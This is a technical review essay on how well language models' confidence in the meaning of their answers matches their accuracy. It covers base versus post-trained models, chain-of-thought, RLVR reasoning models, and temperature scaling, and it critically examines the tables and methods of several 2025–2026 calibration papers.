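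The theory can cover several subjects. If a model were overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, reweighting its outputs the same way for both might not reduce the loss, but reweighting them differently for each subject would. Trivia is easy to tell from arithmetic, so pretraining should correct the miscalibration on each separately.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration for the top meaning but not full calibration, which covers all the alternatives. Correcting the confidence requires only one factor for each confidence value, whereas full calibration requires a separate factor for every meaning, and these factors can depend on the whole probability vector. They consider that family of corrections too large for a model to learn.

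### Base models

The experiments comprise more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The paper's text names Gemini, but its list of models has Gemma, Google's open family.) There were four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, with school arithmetic problems in words
- OpenMathInstruct-2, with mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, with trivia
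- SimpleQA, with factual questions chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o found them hard

Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with chain-of-thought, writing out the reasoning before the answer. The full-sentence examples varied in structure so that the models would word the same answer in different ways. Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per set, estimated confidence from 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, and measured calibration with smECE.

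Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, because both require the same prediction about meaning. The next table gives the smECE of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Version and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
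| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, short phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruct, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruct, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Errors of 0.02 or 0.03 are hardly distinguishable from perfect calibration, because 50 samples per question produce errors of roughly that size by chance.

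Calibration did not depend on model size either. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. This differs from the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, where larger models were better calibrated. The theory sets no minimum size. A small model that often gets the answer wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary as much as its accuracy warrants. But the study did not measure AUROC, so it doesn't show how well these confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

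### Post-training

The proof of Theorem 7 relies on log-loss or another proper score, so the theory predicts nothing about models trained in other ways. Many instruct models in the study were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

A simple case shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose that, on the information available to a model, answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and answer B has a 40 per cent chance. The model gives A with probability q and B otherwise. Log-loss is lowest at q = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when the model always gives A (q = 1), even though A is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

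The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from three versions of one model. The first is the base model, Mistral-7B. The second, a version of Zephyr, adds supervised fine-tuning, which applies log-loss to example replies. The third, another version of Zephyr, also adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that is not based on a proper score. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Luo and colleagues found the same jump in miscalibration after preference training when they tested a different family of models on multiple-choice questions.

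These results fit the claim in the abstract of the 2025 preprint of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which attributes miscalibration to instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning. The conference version's abstract attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. That is broader than the theory or the Mistral comparison supports, since supervised fine-tuning is also instruction-tuning.

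One row of the table above looks more like a measurement fault than overconfidence. The Instruct versions of Qwen3 have an error of about 0.95 with short answers at all three sizes, which requires a confidence of nearly 1 and an accuracy of nearly 0. By default, these models begin a reply with a tag on its own line that opens a passage of reasoning. The researchers discarded short answers with more than 15 characters before the first line break, but the tag is shorter than that. If the extraction program returned the tag as the answer, almost every reply would count as the same wrong answer. The errors of about 0.5 for sentences more plausibly reflect real overconfidence.

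More accurate instruct models may also seem better calibrated simply because their calibration error has a lower maximum. An overconfident model's calibration error is largest when it is always certain, and then equals one minus its accuracy. An overconfident model that is right 90 per cent of the time can therefore have an error of at most 0.1. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the one this limit creates.

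### Chain-of-thought

Base models that were calibrated when answering mathematical questions directly became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Their calibration error in the table rises from about 0.02 to more than 0.20. Both conditions use mathematical questions, so the subject can't be the cause.

The underconfidence comes from comparing one solution's chance of being right with the accuracy of a vote. Suppose each solution has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right number and the mistakes are spread over many wrong numbers. Out of 50 solutions, about 30 are right, and no wrong number appears nearly as often. The most common answer is then almost always right, but its share is only about 60 per cent. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often led by only a little.

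The theory predicts that a base model cannot lower its log-loss by favouring the lines of reasoning that lead to its most common answer, because it cannot identify them while writing.

With chain-of-thought, instruct models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. One plausible reason is that mistakes on easy problems are mostly random slips, while a model may misunderstand a hard problem the same way each time, so the same wrong answer wins the vote with a large share.

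Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the data, because OpenMathInstruct-2 consists of synthetic problems and some of its reference answers may be wrong. If a model were right on 95 per cent of problems with a confidence of 0.95, and one reference answer in ten were wrong, its measured accuracy would be only about 0.86. The effect would be much smaller for a base model answering directly, because its confidence is low on competition problems. At a confidence of 0.2, the same rate of wrong reference answers would add an error of only 0.02. Wrong reference answers might therefore account for much of the 0.10 to 0.15 error of the Qwen3 instruct models with chain-of-thought.

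### Can a model learn to predict its own answers?

To test their explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well models can predict their own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added to each a small adapter, a set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. For each GSM8K training question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model, extracted the final answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers from the question alone. For chain-of-thought, the adapter had to give the number the base model would have reached, without writing out the reasoning.

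They then tested the adapters on 2,000 other questions, using

gap = adapter's log-loss − semantic entropy of the base model's answers

The gap is the KL divergence between the base model's distribution over answers and the adapter's prediction of it, so a perfect adapter has a gap of zero. Five models and three answer styles gave 15 pairs of gap and calibration error. Where the gap was small, the base model was well calibrated. The cases with large gaps and large errors were the chain-of-thought ones and the smallest model answering in sentences.

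This supports the theory but leaves room for other explanations. The correlation comes largely from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which differ in more than predictability. For example, chain-of-thought answers are much longer and more often right. The smallest model's sentences are stronger evidence, because there a direct style failed both tests. However, that is only one data point, and all 15 points come from one family of models and one set of questions.

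### Reasoning models in 2026

Developers now commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on a program's check of whether the final answer is right. Most 2026 work on these models' calibration does not measure confidence by agreement between repeated answers, so it tests the theory only indirectly.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, attribute the loss of calibration to the reward, which does not penalize confident mistakes. This is the same incentive as in the example with answers A and B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, through training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

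The variance of the confidence also fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 to 0.03), so the model ended up with almost the same confidence on every question. A temperature above 1 could spread these values out again, but that would help only if the small remaining differences separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident, while instruct models are underconfident on GSM8K. Both findings can be true because they can concern different probabilities. That paper uses the confidence a model reports with a single answer, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues compare the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer is correct. A model that is right in 60 per cent of its attempts and reports a confidence of 0.8 is overconfident about each attempt. If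 its errors scatter across different answers, it is also underconfident by the second measure, because the most common answer has a share of only 0.6 but an accuracy near 1.

Indirect evidence also suggests that base models start out better calibrated. *BaseCal* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small projection that maps a post-trained model's last hidden states back to those of its base model. The base model's output layer then computes a confidence for the post-trained model's answer. Across five data sets and three model families, this gave an ECE 42.9 per cent lower on average than the best earlier methods that use no labels. Such a large improvement from going back to the base model suggests that post-training had made the probabilities less well calibrated.

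### What this means for temperature

For a base model that answers directly, the right temperature is close to 1, and changing it worsens calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives one meaning a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and each meaning has only one wording, which is a single token. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises the confidence to 0.84, but the accuracy is still 0.7. People often lower the temperature to get more dependable answers, but here that would make the model overconfident.

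A single temperature is better suited to correcting overconfidence from reward training. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the model from becoming completely certain. Under this penalty, the best probability for each answer is its original probability times exp(reward / penalty strength), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is calibrated, every question has two possible answers, the reward for an answer is its chance of being right, and the penalty strength is 0.5.

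| Base model's confidence and accuracy | Confidence after training | Temperature that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.4 |

The required temperatures differ, but T = 1.8 would bring all four confidences within 2 percentage points of the accuracy. This may be why Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct their RLHF models with one temperature on three tests. The case is idealised, because real rewards also depend on qualities such as tone.

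As in the earlier two-class example, no single temperature can correct errors in opposite directions. With chain-of-thought, the instruct models need higher confidence on GSM8K and lower confidence on OpenMathInstruct-2. Suppose a model divides its probability between two meanings on every question, with a confidence of 0.8 in its answer, and is right on 97 per cent of the easier GSM8K problems and 60 per cent of the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. If temperature affected two meanings as it affects two classes, GSM8K would need T = 0.40 and OpenMathInstruct-2 would need T = 3.4. Fitting one temperature to an equal mixture would give T = 1.07, which would lower the confidence to 0.785 and leave an error of 18.5 percentage points on each set.

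A test on the mixture would not reveal the problem. The combined accuracy is also 0.785, so the measured calibration error would be zero. Even before fitting, it would be only 1.5 points. Calibration error can therefore be low on a mixed benchmark even when it is large on every part of it.

Fitting a separate temperature for each set would solve this example, but only for users who know which kind of question they have. The sets are also not fully separate, since about 16 per cent of the problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 derive from GSM8K. If a model is underconfident on those problems and overconfident on the rest, even a temperature fitted to OpenMathInstruct-2 alone is a compromise between the two.

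The best temperature also depends on the answer style. A base model that is calibrated at T = 1 when it answers directly would need its confidence raised when it uses chain-of-thought. On competition problems, the Qwen3 instruct models had calibration errors of about 0.5 when answering in a sentence and between 0.10 and 0.15 when reasoning first, so a temperature that corrects the first style could overcorrect the second.

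The two-class calculation doesn't account for how temperature affects chain-of-thought reasoning. On easy problems, a lower temperature can raise confidence by preventing random errors, which brings the share of samples that give the top answer closer to the accuracy of the vote. On hard problems, a higher temperature introduces new errors at every step, so it may reduce accuracy as well as confidence.

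## Does a fitted temperature calibrate confidence over meanings?

Many instruct models are too confident in their top meaning, and a single temperature above 1 might bring that confidence down to their accuracy. Lamb and colleagues (2026) tested this on the instruct models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-8B ("Mistral" in the tables below). The models answered questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory (closed-book), while each SQuAD prompt included a passage containing the answer (open-book). Every prompt also included solved examples to keep the answers short, ten for the closed-book sets and four for SQuAD.

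Two workshop papers preceded the 2026 paper. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) studied both pretrained and fine-tuned models. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* introduced a loss called selective logit smoothing and claimed only that a single temperature "can improve" calibration over meanings when paired with a suitable loss. The 2026 paper uses neither that loss nor pretrained models, and makes the stronger claim that temperature scaling consistently improves both calibration and discrimination. Leaving out pretrained models matters because *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that these models need almost no correction when they answer directly.

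### How the temperature is chosen

The 2026 paper compares five ways of setting the next-token probabilities:

- a fixed temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy
- a fixed temperature of 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues used
- a single fitted temperature
- adaptive temperature scaling (ATS), which predicts a temperature for every token
- diagonal Platt scaling, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset

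From each set of questions, Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 to fit the corrections, 2,000 to choose between settings and 2,000 to test the result. They drew ten answers per question, computed the seven measures of semantic confidence and averaged the scores over four runs.

They fitted the corrections with two losses, both of which compare the model's next-token probabilities with the tokens of the reference answer. One is ordinary log-loss, and the other is selective smoothing, ATS's own loss, with its constant α set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. These values lead to very different temperatures. If the top token is right 60 per cent of the time, the idealised formula given earlier for selective smoothing gives a best confidence of 0.93, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.33 for the four values of α in that order.

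Each combination of model and question set therefore had up to five candidate temperatures, one from log-loss and four from selective smoothing. For each measure of semantic confidence, they kept the candidate with the lowest Brier score on the 2,000 validation questions. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the confidence in the top meaning and the outcome, which is 1 if that meaning is right and 0 if it is wrong.

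The labels are thus used twice, first as tokens to predict and then to test whole answers. The token losses only provide a short list of temperatures, and the choice among them depends on calibration and discrimination over meanings. Good results would therefore show that some temperature between about 1 and 2.4 suits meanings, but not that calibrating tokens is enough to calibrate meanings.

### Large gains from memory, none with a passage

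The next table gives the calibration error (ACE) of the simplest measure, E-SC, which is the share of the ten samples that have the most common meaning. The two fixed-temperature columns use the paper's labels, which may be swapped, as discussed below.

| Model and questions | Labelled T = 1 | Labelled T = 0.5 | Fitted | Fitted T | Platt | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
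| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
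| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

The benefit is clearest on Natural Questions, where the fitted temperature has a lower error than both fixed temperatures for all three models and all seven measures. Apart from Qwen's 0.155, the closed-book errors after fitting are between 0.05 and 0.08. This range may be close to the lowest error that ten samples allow, since in the earlier example sampling noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.07.

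On SQuAD, fitting the temperature made calibration worse. The error is higher than in the row labelled 0.5 for every model and measure. Lamb and colleagues call the effect on Qwen negligible, which is fair, but Mistral's error rises to 0.104. Mistral answers about 94 per cent of these questions correctly without any correction, so overconfidence could produce an error of at most 0.06. The fitted temperature has therefore probably made the model underconfident.

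One likely cause is that token losses penalise correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05, and its chosen answer is right on 95 questions in 100, so it is already calibrated. If the reference is worded differently on 15 of those 95 questions, and the loss treats these as mistakes, the model's measured accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Lowering its confidence to match takes a temperature of 2.1, and the model is then underconfident by 15 percentage points.

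Choosing the temperature by Brier score did not prevent the damage, probably because T = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, was not among the candidates. For Llama on SQuAD, the Brier score for E-SC is 0.067 with the fitted temperature, compared with 0.051 and 0.056 in the two fixed rows. The fitted temperature was 1.38 for six of the seven measures and 1.40 for the other, so 1.38 may have been the lowest candidate. Adding T = 1 to the candidates would be a simple safeguard.

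The pattern does not depend on how ACE forms its bins. For Qwen, Lamb and colleagues also saw it in CORP-MCB, a score that needs no bins. CORP-MCB fits the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy and measures how much the Brier score would fall if the curve's values replaced the original confidences. With E-SC, it drops from 0.121 in the row labelled 0.5 to 0.034 after fitting on Natural Questions, and from 0.035 to 0.010 on TriviaQA. On SQuAD it rises from 0.004 to 0.008.

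### Two labels that may be exchanged

All the fitted temperatures are 1 or higher, so the models were overconfident at T = 1. A temperature of 0.5 makes a model even more confident, so it should be worse than 1. But in eight of the nine rows of the table above, the results labelled 0.5 are better than those labelled 1, often by a wide margin.

For Mistral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature is 1.00 for five of the seven measures. Dividing the logits by 1.00 changes nothing so, as a check, the fitted results for those five should match the results labelled T = 1.

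| Measure | ACE, fitted T = 1.00 | ACE, labelled 0.5 | AUROC, fitted T = 1.00 | AUROC, labelled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-SC | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.844 | 0.843 |
| B-SC | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| IC-SC | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.852 | 0.842 |
| T-SC | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| G-SC | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.845 | 0.843 |

Four of the five measures match the row labelled 0.5 almost exactly, but IC-SC does not, so the paper may also list a wrong temperature there.

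The direction of the errors also suggests that the labels were swapped. Qwen is right on about a third of Natural Questions, so an error of 0.487 must come mainly from overconfidence. If the labels are correct, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 made Qwen more overconfident (the error rose from 0.319 to 0.487), and raising it further to 2.41 made it much less so (the error fell to 0.155). A higher temperature can raise the confidence in a meaning on individual questions, but it is hard to see why it would raise average confidence over 2,000 questions and then lower it at a still higher temperature. If the labels were swapped, the error falls steadily as the temperature rises.

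Mistral on SQuAD has the opposite problem. By the same reasoning as before, its error of 0.081 in the row labelled 0.5 is too large for overconfidence alone, so the model is probably underconfident there. A higher temperature should make that worse, but the row labelled 1 has an error of only 0.060. If the labels are exchanged again, the error rises with temperature as expected, from 0.060 at T = 0.5 to 0.081 at T = 1 and 0.104 at T = 1.09. The last increase is still surprisingly large for such a small change in temperature.

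Two other explanations do not fit Llama's results for Natural Questions, where the fitted temperature is 2.00. If the code had applied fitted temperatures on top of a default of 0.5, the combined temperature would be 1 and the error should match the row labelled 1, at 0.356. If the listed values were inverse temperatures, the true temperature would be 0.5 and the error should be 0.158. The actual error is 0.057. Swapped labels are the simplest explanation, though an unreported difference in sampling settings might produce a similar pattern.

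The project page, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), has the same labels and no correction, so the question is still open. Sampling answers from one of the models at both temperatures would settle it.

The next table shows by how many percentage points fitting reduces the E-SC error compared with T = 1 under each reading. Negative numbers mean that fitting made calibration worse.

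| Model and questions | Gain over T = 1, labels as printed | Gain over T = 1, labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 29.9 | 10.1 |
| Llama, SQuAD | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 22.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 33.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 11.1 | −0.2 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 24.5 | 3.2 |
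| Mistral, SQuAD | −4.4 | −2.3 |

With the labels exchanged, the average gain on the closed-book sets would shrink from 22.5 points to 6.7. That would still be useful, especially for Qwen, but Mistral would gain nothing on TriviaQA. The advice on fixed temperatures would also reverse. The printed results favour 0.5 over 1 for anyone who cannot fit a temperature, but after the exchange 0.5 would be the worst setting in most cases, as expected for overconfident models.

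In their abstract, Lamb and colleagues describe fixed temperatures as systematically miscalibrated, which holds for the closed-book sets under either reading. Some smaller findings would change. For example, the mixed results described earlier for taking the final answer from the top group at temperature 1 would instead apply to temperature 0.5.

### A different temperature for each task and measure

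The method fits a single temperature at a time, but that temperature differs a lot between cases. Each cell below gives the range of fitted temperatures over the seven measures.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.21–1.63 | 1.47–2.00 | 1.38–1.40 |
| Qwen | 1.32–2.07 | 2.03–2.41 | 1.59–2.20 |
| Mistral | 1.00–1.18 | 1.28–1.70 | 1.09–1.27 |

All three models need their highest temperatures on Natural Questions, although TriviaQA also consists of short factual questions that they answer from memory. The models are less accurate on Natural Questions (Llama gets 42.5 per cent right, compared with 71.9 per cent on TriviaQA), so the same confidence overstates their accuracy by more. Lamb and colleagues do not report what happens when a temperature fitted on one set is used on another. They defend fitting one per task as ordinary practice, similar to adapting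 a model to a new field with a little extra training, and cite Desai and Durrett's finding that temperatures carry over poorly.

They also say the method needs only "a small held-out set". That is plausible, because fitting a single number takes little data, but their own fits used about 60,000 questions each. A user with 500 labelled questions could probably do nearly as well, though the experiments do not test this.

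The differences between measures in the same cell make the method less convenient than fitting a classifier's temperature. Changing a classifier's temperature only requires recomputing the softmax, but changing a token-level temperature requires generating the answers again. A user who switches from E-SC to another measure may therefore have to start over. Choosing among five temperatures with 2,000 validation questions and ten samples each takes 100,000 generated answers for each model and set of questions.

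The choice of measure still matters after fitting. Five measures besides E-SC also have a fitted temperature of 2.41 for Qwen on Natural Questions, but their errors range from 0.083 for T-SC to 0.192 for IC-SC. Consistent with this, the paper reports that some correlations between measures for Llama on the same questions drop from above 0.9 at the fixed temperatures to about 0.65 at the fitted ones. The measures can differ more when the answers are more varied.

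The fitted temperature also depends on the number of samples. When a model is sampled ten times, the share of answers with the most common meaning overstates its confidence on average. A temperature that makes this share match the accuracy also partly corrects that bias. The bias is smaller with 50 samples, so the same temperature may then be slightly too high.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

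A classifier's temperature has little effect on AUROC, but a token-level temperature can change it substantially. The next table gives AUROC for the likelihood-based measure L-SC. The baseline is the row labelled 0.5, which is the better of the two fixed rows in nearly every case.

| Model and questions | Labelled T = 0.5 | Fitted | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.833 |
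| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.741 | 0.810 | 0.736 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.773 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.831 | 0.870 | 0.839 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.751 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.654 | 0.702 | 0.649 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.865 | 0.847 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Fitting the temperature raised AUROC in all nine cases, including on SQuAD, where it made calibration worse. The results for other measures were less consistent. For Mistral on Natural Questions, AUROC fell on five of the seven measures, including a drop from 0.748 to 0.728 with E-SC. For Llama on the same questions, it fell from 0.739 to 0.709 with the Gibbs measure G-SC.

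Much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. When a model is very confident, all ten answers often agree, which gives the question a confidence of exactly 1. Suppose the answers are unanimous on 98 per cent of the questions a model gets right and 91 per cent of those it gets wrong, and all other questions share one lower confidence. AUROC is then 0.5 + (0.98 − 0.91) / 2, or about 0.54. Similar ties may explain why Qwen's E-SC on SQuAD has an AUROC of only 0.534 in the row labelled 1, compared with 0.618 in the row labelled 0.5 and 0.726 after fitting. A higher temperature makes the answers vary on questions where the model has plausible alternatives, so fewer questions tie. The order of the two fixed rows is another sign that their labels were swapped, because there should be more ties at 0.5 than at 1.

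A rise in AUROC does not always benefit the user. The final answer comes from the top group, and a high temperature can change which group that is. If this replaces some low-confidence right answers with low-confidence wrong ones, AUROC can rise while accuracy falls. The Brier score has the same weakness, since a wrong answer with very low confidence scores almost perfectly. The accuracies Lamb and colleagues tabulate are for the uncorrected models, with answers generated by beam search (which looks for a highly probable answer instead of sampling one), so they do not show whether fitting the temperature loses any right answers.

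Selective accuracy curves come closer to what a user needs. They show the share of remaining answers that are right after the system declines the questions it is least confident about. Lamb and colleagues report that, for Qwen, a fitted temperature makes accuracy rise faster as the system declines more questions. On SQuAD the benefit appears even when the system declines only a few questions, while on TriviaQA it appears mainly when the system declines many.

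Fitting the temperature also makes semantic entropy better at detecting errors. With shares from E-SC and the final answer taken from the top group, its AUROC for Qwen on SQuAD is 0.569 and 0.666 in the two fixed rows and 0.780 after fitting. On TriviaQA, the figures are 0.766, 0.834 and 0.853. The gains were smaller when Lamb and colleagues followed earlier work and judged a separate answer made of the most likely token at each step, and on Natural Questions five of the seven measures had a slightly lower AUROC after fitting than in the row labelled 0.5.

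### Did the flexible methods overfit filler tokens?

Adaptive temperature scaling and diagonal Platt scaling can both reproduce a single temperature, so if they are fully fitted with the same token loss, they should do at least as well on the examples used for fitting. But both did worse than a single temperature on confidence over meanings in the closed-book sets. Lamb and colleagues offer a different reason for each method.

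They argue that ATS uses its millions of parameters to lower the loss on filler tokens, such as stop words and punctuation, which are common but carry little meaning. As evidence, they state that ATS often reached a training loss near zero, while a single temperature had a higher training loss but better semantic confidence. They give no figures for these losses.

A loss near zero is difficult to explain by overfitting. A temperature never changes the order of the tokens, even if it is different at every position. So where the model's top token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, and its log-loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Llama gets 57.5 per cent of Natural Questions wrong, and in nearly every wrong answer the top token must differ from the reference at one or more positions. If the reference answers average five tokens, the top token is wrong at 11.5 per cent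 of positions or more, so the average log-loss is at least 0.08. With selective smoothing the minimum is higher, about 0.14 even with α = 0.1. An average log-loss of 0.01 would require the top token to be right at more than 98 per cent of positions.

That might happen on SQuAD, where the models are right about 95 per cent of the time. But ATS has only slightly higher error than a single temperature there, and the large differences are on the closed-book sets. If ATS's loss was near zero on those too, the loss may have included tokens outside the answer, such as the prompt.

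The answers also contain little filler. The prompts ask for a name or a short phrase, and the reference answers are just as short. Some tokens in a name are easy to predict, like "Washington" after "George", and might play the same role as filler. But a model should be confident in those tokens, and learning this would do harm only if it also distorted the temperature at the token that decides the answer.

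"Overfitting" may also be the wrong word. An overfitted correction does well on the examples used for fitting and badly on new ones. A correction that predicts filler well on both has a different problem, because it was fitted to the wrong objective. The paper reports no comparison of token loss on training and test questions, which would distinguish the two problems. It also doesn't report fitting ATS only to the tokens that carry the answer, which would directly test the role of filler.

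The comparison may also put ATS at a disadvantage. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* reports improvements of 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods after fitting the ATS block on general instruction data, which has longer and more varied replies. Lamb and colleagues fitted the block to short answers from one set of questions at a time, which gave it less to learn from.

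They give a different explanation for diagonal Platt scaling, which can change the ranking of tokens and so might suppress an important token in favour of a common one. This method is vector scaling with the vocabulary as its classes, and many tokens never occur in the reference answers. Lowering the offset of such a token always reduces the log-loss, so a long enough fit would make the token very unlikely, and the model would then do poorly on any new answer that needs it.

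The results suggest that the fit never got that far. For Llama and Qwen, the Platt errors in the E-SC table are all within 0.01 of the row labelled 0.5. If the labels are swapped, that row is the uncorrected model, and Platt scaling barely changed it. The training settings make this plausible. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update, almost regardless of gradient size. The learning rate was 0.0001 for the single temperature and 0.00001 for Platt scaling. In the time that Qwen's temperature rose from 1 to 2.41, a Platt multiplier would have fallen from 1 to about 0.86, which corresponds to a temperature of only 1.16.

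This is not a strict limit, since the temperature may have settled early and left the multipliers more time to change. Platt scaling clearly affected Mistral, whose error on TriviaQA is 0.109 with it, compared with 0.062 in the row labelled 0.5. But for the other two models, the experiment is weak evidence that a well-fitted Platt correction would fail. The experiment's version of Platt scaling also multiplies raw logits, which did badly for vector scaling in CalArena's ImageNet experiments, and it lacks the adaptive penalties that made vector scaling reliable with many classes.

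### No independent replication so far

The evidence that a fitted temperature calibrates confidence over meanings comes almost entirely from one group. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* makes the same claims, but it is another version of the same paper. There seems to be no independent replication yet. A replication could resolve the doubt about the labels and test larger models. The three models in the study date from 2024, have at most 8 billion parameters, and answer without writing out any reasoning.

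The closest independent work, *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026), applies a temperature after the answers have been sampled. It represents each answer by an embedding, a vector that is similar for answers with similar meanings. It then combines the vectors into a matrix whose eigenvalues reflect how far the answers agree, and applies temperature scaling to those eigenvalues. For example, if eight of ten answers share one vector and the other two share another at right angles to it, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. The answers stay the same, so this method cannot show whether applying a temperature to the tokens would calibrate confidence over meanings.

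## Is it better to correct the confidence in a meaning directly?

A token-level temperature changes what a language model writes, so testing each new temperature means generating all the answers again. The alternative is to keep the answers and correct the confidence computed from them. The user samples ten answers per question at the model's ordinary temperature, groups them by meaning and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. The user then checks on labelled questions how often the largest group's answer is right when it has a share of that size. Lamb and colleagues compared only ways of changing the token probabilities, so their results don't show how much of the improvement this correction would have achieved.

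### Four corrections of the same share

Suppose a user has 500 labelled questions with ten answers each, grouped by meaning, and the largest group's share of the answers takes only four values across the questions. When that share is 0.4, two other groups have 0.3 each. When it is 0.6 or 0.8, the remaining answers form one group.

| Largest share | Questions | Accuracy | Platt scaling | Binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature of 2 on the shares |
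|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Platt scaling, applied here to the share s itself, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

On these questions, log-loss is lowest at about a = 3.9 and b = −2.5. Fitting two parameters requires few labels, but the curve cannot reproduce the dip at 0.8.

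Binning replaces each share with the accuracy observed at that share. Isotonic regression does the same, but with the constraint that the corrected confidence cannot fall as the share rises. Where two neighbouring accuracies are in the wrong order, it averages them, so 0.52 and 0.48 both become 0.50. This is reasonable here because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so the drop is probably due to chance.

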